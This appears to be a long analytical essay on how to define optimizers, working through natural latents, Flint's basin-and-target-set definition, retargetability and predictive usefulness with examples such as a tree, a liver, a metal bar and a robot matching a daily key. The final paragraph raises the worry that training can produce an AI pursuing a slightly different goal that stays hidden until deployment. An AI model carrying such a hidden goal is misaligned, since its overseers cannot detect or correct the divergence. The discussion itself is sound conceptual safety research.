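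The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of its constant. For two yes-or-no observables, at least one of two simple latents, one that never varies or a copy of one observable, always has a total error of at most 0.5 bits. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem is therefore informative only if the stochastic error is below about 0.0003 bits, and with a constant of 96, only if it is below about 0.005 bits. The limits are looser for observables that share millions of bits, such as two chunks of gas.

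A related conjecture looks more doubtful. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post from May 2025, offered money for a proof that any two observables have an approximately *maximal* redundant variable, one that contains nearly all the information in every other approximately redundant variable. A natural latent is such a variable when one exists, but the conjecture also covers cases without one. An early reader sketched an objection using many independent pairs of noisy copies. If X₁ contains a hundred fair coins and X₂ contains a copy of each that agrees 89 per cent of the time, any one coin is redundant to within 0.5 bits, but a variable containing all hundred would have an error of 50 bits. The reader acknowledged a gap in the argument.

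Another commenter has since claimed a full counterexample. Let X₁ be a string of coin flips, and let X₂ be a copy of the string that is occasionally blank. If the string has 20 flips and X₂ is blank one time in a million, each single flip is redundant to within a millionth of a bit. One candidate for the maximal variable is the whole string, which contains every flip but has an error of 20 millionths of a bit. Another is a copy of X₂, but its error is about 21 millionths because X₁ gives no information about whether X₂ is blank. Longer strings and rarer blanks make both errors as large as we like relative to the single-flip error. The commenter claims a proof that covers all other candidates.

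The arithmetic supports the claim, although Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have publicly said whether they accept it. The counterexample doesn't affect the theorem about deterministic latents, which has its own proof. But it suggests that we cannot always define D by taking the largest variable that several observables approximately share.

### What the observers must already share

Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial. The two boxes of sensors show why. If we group the readings by corner, the natural latent is the room's warmth. If we put both thermometers in X₁ and both spider detectors in X₂, the observables are independent, so the natural latent is a constant and the description no longer includes warmth.

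One reply is that the observers need to agree about only two parts of the world. Another is that distance gives a reason to prefer some divisions to others. This choice isn't circular, because someone who knew physics but had never classified an optimizer could group sensors by location. We could also look for latents that persist across many divisions, but we would then have to specify which divisions count, as with the axes for clustering dogs.

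A related theory, *condensation*, compares whole models with many latent variables and gives conditions under which two agents' models will use the same ones. Its conclusions also depend on assumptions about the agents' models.

The observers must also share a probability distribution. If they were certain that the ball was already on the valley floor, its position would have only four possible values, and there would be nothing to contract. A distribution based only on undisturbed runs would leave out any recovery from interference, such as the recovery of Flint's square-root program. Somebody has to decide which disturbances to include and how likely they are, and the theorem provides no way to do so.

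### Dogs, atoms and missing latents

A carbon atom from a dog is no different from one from a cat. So if each atom is a separate observable, "dog" is not redundant across the observables and is therefore not a natural latent, even though it seems to be the concept the hypothesis most needs to explain.

We can avoid this by grouping many small observables into a few large ones, which Wentworth and Lorell recommend partly because it improves the error bounds. With the biased coin, if each observable is a single flip, the two observables share only about 0.08 bits, so a constant latent is nearly as good as any other and the median has no role. With batches of 1,000 flips, the median becomes a useful summary. Similarly, a tissue sample contains a genome that identifies a dog, though no single atom does. Alternatively, we can relax redundancy and require only that the latent be readable when any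 one observable is missing, just as a dog is still recognizable with one atom removed.

Both remedies involve a choice of scale. If the pieces are too small, they share almost nothing, and if they are too large, there may be only one. Often a range of sizes gives the same latent. In a gas, for example, any chunk works if it contains enough molecules to determine the temperature. It is less clear that such a range exists for a thermostat, which has few parts, most of them without duplicates.

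Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one must be a quantity that each observable determines on its own, and the observables must be independent once its value is known. The coins that agree 89 per cent of the time have no such latent. Every combination of heads and tails is possible, so each coin on its own can determine only a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the coins independent. Approximate deterministic latents do no better than the 0.5-bit error above.

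D could therefore be empty, in which case we would have to say that the invariance criterion gives no verdict. Independent observables do have a natural latent, but it is a constant, and every system scores 0 bits under it. We would have to exclude constants by hand, as with the single-block grouping.

Wentworth and Lorell answer the worry about existence partly by pointing to how well people understand one another. Successful communication shows that people's concepts are similar, but similar brains, senses and needs could also explain this, so it is only weak evidence that the concepts meet the mathematical conditions.

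### Observers with other senses and interests

Suppose a person and a bat each observe the two ends of a barn. Shape and colour might be natural latents for the person, who sees the same paint at both ends, while shape and texture might be natural latents for the bat, which hears echoes. Both sets of variables meet the conditions, but they are different. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to observers who share their observables.

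We can recover what the two descriptions share by letting X₁ be what the person sees and X₂ what the bat hears. If shape accounts for everything the sights and echoes have in common, it is the natural latent between them. One commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested a similar approach for groups of agents whose observations partly overlap. The idea was to find the latents shared by every agent by sorting latents according to which collections of observations determine them.

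The more observers we include, the less they can all agree on. If one of them is an animal that senses only light and dark, they can agree on almost nothing. Requiring agreement among all possible observers would therefore leave D with hardly any variables except constants, so someone has to decide which observers count. That decision could rest on physical facts, such as which signals reach a given place, in which case it need not refer to anybody's goals.

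A separate difficulty is that people have different interests. Someone who has bet on the north spider will track it, whatever the theorem implies about translation. Someone who never needs to predict one corner of the room from the other has no reason to use a mediator, and Bob's side of the guarantee then fails. Wentworth and Lorell do give reasons to expect convergence, though they present them as intuitions, not theorems. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest summary that still connects the observables, and a system that must cope with faulty inputs should favour information that appears in many places.

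Even if both expectations are right, they concern the variables that observers use for prediction. A target can be something few others would track, such as the position of one marked molecule in a box of gas. A machine that kept the molecule in the left half would fit Flint's definition well, but if the observables were two separate chunks of the gas, D would include no description that mentions the molecule. We could add the molecule to the observables because the machine's designer cares about it, but then we would be choosing descriptions by an agent's goals, which is the circularity that natural latents were supposed to avoid.

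## Which systems would the criterion accept, and which would it miss?

The criterion may get other systems wrong besides the machine that guards a marked molecule. We can check by applying it to five systems about which people have fairly firm opinions: the steel plate with ten dummy variables, the metal bar, the tree in a sealed plot, the liver of a person earning money, and a hypothetical robot that turns 20 coins each day to match a new random 20-bit key.

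We can try three candidates for D on each system. The first contains every description. The second contains only the lumpable groupings of a sealed system modelled down to the atom. The third contains only natural latents over two simultaneous views, such as photographs, thermal images or blood samples. For the third, we measure a set by counting the values that can be told apart using the views. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the verdicts and numbers are only illustrative.

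| System | Every description | Lumpable groupings of the atoms | Natural latents | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate with dummy variables | Undetermined | Not an optimizer | Not an optimizer (0 bits) | Not an optimizer |
| Metal bar | Undetermined | Not an optimizer | Optimizer (6.7 bits) | Not an optimizer |
| Tree | Undetermined | Not an optimizer | Optimizer by height (4.4 bits), not by shape (0.58 bits) | Optimizer |
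| Liver | Undetermined | Not an optimizer | Optimizer, by blood sugar (2 bits) | Optimizer of blood chemistry, not of income |
| Robot with a daily key | Undetermined | Not an optimizer | Optimizer if both views show the key (20 bits), otherwise not (0 bits) | Optimizer |

If the criterion admits every description, all five systems are left undetermined, because adding dummy variables can make any system count as an optimizer, while grouping all states into a single block always makes it fail. If the criterion admits only lumpable groupings of the atoms, it rejects all five, because reversible dynamics never merge two blocks into one. Neither version distinguishes a tree from a steel plate, so only the verdicts from natural latents need a closer look.

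### A tree's shape and a liver's income

Suppose a tree grows one metre a year for 20 years, and each year its top leans in one of three directions. If two photographs show only its height, 21 possible heights all lead to 20 metres, and the contraction is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. If the photographs also show the bends, a tree of n metres can have 3ⁿ shapes. A full-grown tree can then have about 3.5 billion shapes, two-thirds of all the shapes possible at any age. The contraction is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, so the tree fails the criterion.

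In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls the tree's target set tiny, but he compares it with all the ways of arranging the same atoms, most of which are a hazy gas. His definition requires comparing it with the basin, which he limits to arrangements that already contain a viable tree. Growth adds detail, so describing a growing thing more finely can make its target set look larger.

The liver helps to keep blood sugar steady. Suppose that any whole-number reading from 3 to 10 returns to 5 or 6 within a few hours. Samples from both arms show the same figure, so blood sugar is a natural latent, and its eight possible values narrow to two, a contraction of 2 bits. The criterion would therefore accept the liver as an optimizer, which seems right. But Filan wanted to know whether the liver optimizes its owner's income, and the criterion can't answer that because it classifies systems without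 naming a goal. Requiring goals to translate between descriptions would help, because no set of bank balances corresponds to a blood sugar of 5 or 6.

Readers of Filan's post suggested other ways to reject the claim that the liver optimizes for money. One proposed that health mediates between the liver and the bank balance, so we should call the liver a health optimizer. The same reader noted that this argument needs a complexity penalty, since otherwise the best description of any object is that it maximizes its own exact physical effects. The penalty depends on vocabulary, because a medical scientist finds "detoxifies the blood" as simple as other people find "keeps you healthy". Health is also not a natural latent here, since nobody can determine a person's health from a bank statement.

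Another reader would require an optimizer to sense the quantity it optimizes and to have at least two possible responses to it. The liver senses blood but not bank accounts, so it would not count as optimizing a bank balance, and a bottle cap senses nothing. The reader admitted that a bubble rising through water would qualify if we said it could have moved differently.

Income is a further problem because it has no ceiling. If we count balances in whole dollars up to a million, the contraction is 1 bit for a target of 500,000 or more, but only about 0.014 bits for a target of 10,000 or more. A person who skilfully keeps earning money may therefore fail a test that a blood sugar reading passes.

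### Settling without a goal

Suppose an insulated metal bar has two halves that average 50 degrees, and two thermal cameras record the temperature of the left half to the nearest degree. The left half can start anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees, and the right half starts at 100 minus that temperature. Both halves end at 50, so 101 possible readings narrow to one, a contraction of 6.7 bits.

This result holds under many changes of description. In Fahrenheit there are 181 readings, and the contraction is 7.5 bits. In bands of ten degrees Celsius it is 3.5 bits. If the cameras record four quarters of the bar instead of two halves, 686,901 combinations average 50 degrees, and the contraction is 19.4 bits. Temperature is also the standard example of a natural latent. By the criterion, the bar is therefore a better optimizer than the tree, although it has no goal in any ordinary sense.

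We could again reject the bar by weighting each temperature by its number of arrangements, but a commenter on Flint's essay thought this was the wrong choice, even for the universe, because people care about large-scale states. If we count those, the universe heads for a single state, a thin gas at uniform temperature, which makes it an extremely powerful but extremely slow optimizer. If we count microscopic states instead, we have no reason to exclude the orderly ones from the target set, so the target set equals the basin.

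The tree also fails the criterion under weighting by arrangements. By the second law of thermodynamics, a full-grown tree in a sealed plot and the heat from its growth are compatible with more arrangements than the seed, soil and stored energy at the start. Another reader made the same point about a mushroom in a closed box.

If the plot is open, so that sunlight enters and heat leaves, the criterion accepts the tree again, but it also accepts the iron bar. One kilogram of iron that cools from 100 degrees to a room's 20 degrees loses about 108 joules per kelvin of entropy, or roughly 10²⁵ bits. This is the bar's contraction if we weight each temperature by the number of microscopic arrangements it allows and leave the room out of the system. No choice of measure and boundary tried here accepts the tree and rejects the bar on the grounds that the tree grows towards something while the bar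 merely settles.

The same problem arises with other systems. One forum post points out that under Flint's definition a rocket optimizes for an empty fuel tank, and an animal without food optimizes for thinness, since it ends up thin whatever its starting weight. The review of *The ground of optimization* objects that bacteria, runaway global warming and an expanding vacuum bubble would all count, although their dangers need very different remedies from those of AI. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished proposal, rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill unless someone can justify the notion in theory or show that it is useful.

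### A robot whose target changes every day

Each morning the robot reads its new key and turns the coins to match it, with heads for ones and tails for zeros. If somebody flips a coin later that day, the robot flips it back.

The coins have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements. If we record only the coins, every arrangement is equally likely tomorrow evening, whatever the coins show today. They never settle into a smaller set of arrangements, so the contraction is 0 bits. If we record both the coins and the key, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, and the coins match the key in 2²⁰ of them. By evening the system is always in one of those 2²⁰, so the contraction is 20 bits. The next key almost always breaks the match, and the robot restores it.

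If D contains both descriptions, the criterion leaves the robot undetermined. Enlarging D cannot help, because a larger class never accepts more systems. Requiring lumpability would not exclude the coins-only description either. If we look once each evening, the coins form a Markov chain of their own, in which every arrangement is equally likely to follow every other.

A machine that tosses the coins each day and ignores the key would produce the same coin statistics as the robot, so no test of the coins alone can accept one and reject the other.

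A physical difference does exist. Each morning the coins and the key are independent and have 40 bits of entropy together, which falls to 20 by evening. By Daniel C's accounting, the missing bits must go into waste heat or the robot's memory, unless the robot already shares information with the coins. If it has kept a copy of yesterday's key, it knows how the coins lie and can clear them without adding entropy anywhere. If it must release the 20 bits as heat at room temperature, the minimum is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, far too little to notice beside the heat from its motors. Even if we detected that heat, we couldn't infer from it what the robot was trying to do.

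With natural latents, whether the criterion accepts the robot depends on who can see the key. If two cameras each photograph the coins and the key, the latent includes both, and the criterion accepts the robot. If the cameras show only the coins, the latent is the arrangement of the coins, and the criterion rejects the robot. If the cameras also capture three digits of the key, the contraction is 3 bits. Even one digit gives 1 bit, which just meets the threshold. The criterion therefore misses the robot when its goal is private, which is when outsiders would most want to detect that goal.

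We could also treat the coins as one observable and the key as the other. The coins and key are independent in the morning, so the natural latent under Wentworth and Lorell's conditions is a constant. In the evening each determines the other, so the latent is the whole string of 20 digits. The latent's number of possible values rises from one to more than a million over the day, which looks like the opposite of optimization.

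The metal bar behaves in the same way, since its two ends can start at unrelated temperatures and later reach the same one. A spoon in a lake is even more like the robot. Suppose that the spoon and the lake can each be at any whole number of degrees from 0 to 31. The 1,024 possible pairs of temperatures narrow to the 32 in which spoon and lake agree, a contraction of 5 bits, but a year-long record of the spoon alone shows no contraction. If we warm the spoon, it returns to the lake's temperature, and if the lake warms, the spoon follows. The contraction appears once the description includes the lake, just as the robot's appears once the description includes the key.

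Some goals involve no contraction. One reader of Flint's essay imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which would stop caring about the set once somebody disturbed it. The basin and the target set are then identical, so the contraction is 0 bits however well the AI guards the board.

### Redirecting a system to other goals

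Flint's idea of retargetability distinguishes the robot from the spoon. Changing one digit of the key gives the robot a new target, but giving the spoon a new target would require heating a lake. We could require an optimizer to pass the invariance test and also be retargetable by a microscopic change, which would exclude both the bar and the ball.

Adding a condition can only remove systems from the list, though, so the robot with a hidden key would still fail. Whether the tree passes would depend on its age. Flint notes that retargeting a tree means altering the DNA in all of its cells at once, but one small alteration would have been enough when the tree was a single fertilized cell.

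An optimizer also comes closer to failing the retargetability test the better it protects its goal. If the robot stored three copies of the key and went by the majority, changing a single digit would not redirect it. A reader of Flint's essay raised a similar worry about a well-built AI that survives failed servers and corrupted data.

The forum post that mentions the starving animal proposes a condition based on description length instead. Something is an optimizer if, for a wide variety of other goals, describing how to change it into a system that does well at them takes far fewer bits than describing such a system from scratch. Suppose that it takes a million bits to describe the robot. Switching it to a new key takes 20. Teaching it to stack the coins might take 50,000, since it already has a camera and an arm, which saves 950,000 compared with starting from scratch. Starting with a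 toaster saves almost nothing, because a mechanism for browning bread is little help with anything else, and the same is true of the bar and the spoon.

This condition does not refer to the coins' statistics, so a hidden key does not matter to someone who can inspect the robot. It also works with the weaker form of invariance, agreement up to a constant, because changing the language might alter the figures by thousands of bits, which would hardly affect a saving of 950,000 bits.

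A commenter objected that a chess program full of hand-written chess rules would fail the criterion because nobody could easily make it play draughts. The post's writer replied that the program's search procedure would still shorten the description of another player. The writer concedes that an enormous collection of separate methods, one for each goal, would pass, but thinks that a system so capable is worth flagging anyway. The writer also does not require an optimizer to succeed, because people can aim at something and fail badly, as when someone starts a war to improve matters and makes them worse. This creates a harder problem. The robot now counts as an optimizer even when switched off, because "switch it on and give it this key" is a short change.

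### Invariance as a test of objectivity

We could use invariance only to decide whether a verdict is objective, and take the definition of an optimizer from elsewhere, for example by calling a system an optimizer if it is easy to redirect. The bar would then not be a problem. Its halves reach the same temperature whatever units we use and however we divide it up, so this is an objective fact about the bar, but it implies nothing about goals.

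The robot also fares better under a test of objectivity, which could skip any description that cannot express the target. The coins-only description leaves out the key, so it cannot express the claim that the coins end up matching the key. The strict criterion counts this description as a no, even though it does not contradict the claim. The same rule would skip the description of the ball by halves, since no combination of halves picks out the valley floor. A definition built on D could not use this rule without circularity, because we would have to know the target before choosing the descriptions.

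Daniel C's treatment of entropy follows a similar order. He starts from a capacity that ought to be objective, which is how many more molecules Maxwell's demon can sort before its memory is full. He notes that entropy, as usually defined, depends on an observer's beliefs. He instead defines it as the state's Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a choice of computer, but he argues that this choice makes little difference in realistic cases.

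He also explains why beliefs seemed to matter. When observers learn something about the demon's memory, their brains come to share information with it, which they could physically use to free some of the memory. But his account still starts from a coarse-graining that somebody chose, and the constant from changing computers could outweigh everything else in a system as small as 20 coins.

Treating invariance this way avoids most of the false verdicts in the table, but only because it relies on another definition of an optimizer.

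### Judging by usefulness for prediction

One such definition counts a system as an optimizer if we cannot usefully predict its behaviour mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it comes close to maximizing something. Filan describes this definition but rejects it, because anyone with a program's source code can compute what the program will do. A commenter on his post accepted this consequence and concluded that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a system works. The commenter compared bacteria to bubbles in boiling water, which also appear, travel, grow, split and vanish, and said nobody mistakes the bubbles for agents because everyone knows how they work. The reply was that one can completely understand a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options and still see it as an optimization algorithm.

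The objection is much weaker if we specify the predictor. Someone with the source code but little time to run it can still save effort by assuming the system has a goal, as with Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life. Whether a system is an optimizer then depends on the predictor's knowledge and computing power, but any two people who specify the same predictor should agree on the answer.

This standard handles most of the difficult cases well. "The temperature evens out" already predicts what the bar will do, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. If we assume the starving animal is trying to become thin, we will predict the wrong behavior as soon as somebody puts down food, whereas assuming it is trying to eat gives the right prediction. Assuming that the liver maximizes income would not help us predict how it responds to a heavy meal.

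An observer who guesses the robot's 20 coins at random gets them all right about once in a million days, while one who assumes that the robot wants to match the key is right every day. The rule "the coins copy the key" does just as well on days when nothing goes wrong. The goal becomes useful when there is an obstacle, such as a coin rolling under a table or somebody locking the door. If stating the goal takes 100 bits and adding each kind of obstacle to the mechanical rule takes 30, the goal is the shorter description once there are at least four kinds. We never have a reason to replace a mechanical description of a spoon in a lake with a goal.

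The main advantage over invariance is that one poor description cannot disqualify a system. We can predict nothing from the coins-only description, so we discard it in favour of one that includes the key. But somebody still has to think of including the key, and a predictor who never does will see no difference between the robot and the machine that tosses coins.

Usefulness also fails Filan's requirement that a definition identify optimizers without running them. He worried that engineers might train a program to earn high rewards and unknowingly produce one that itself optimizes for something slightly different. If the two goals have coincided in every test so far, both have predicted the program's behaviour equally well, and the difference will show only after deployment.
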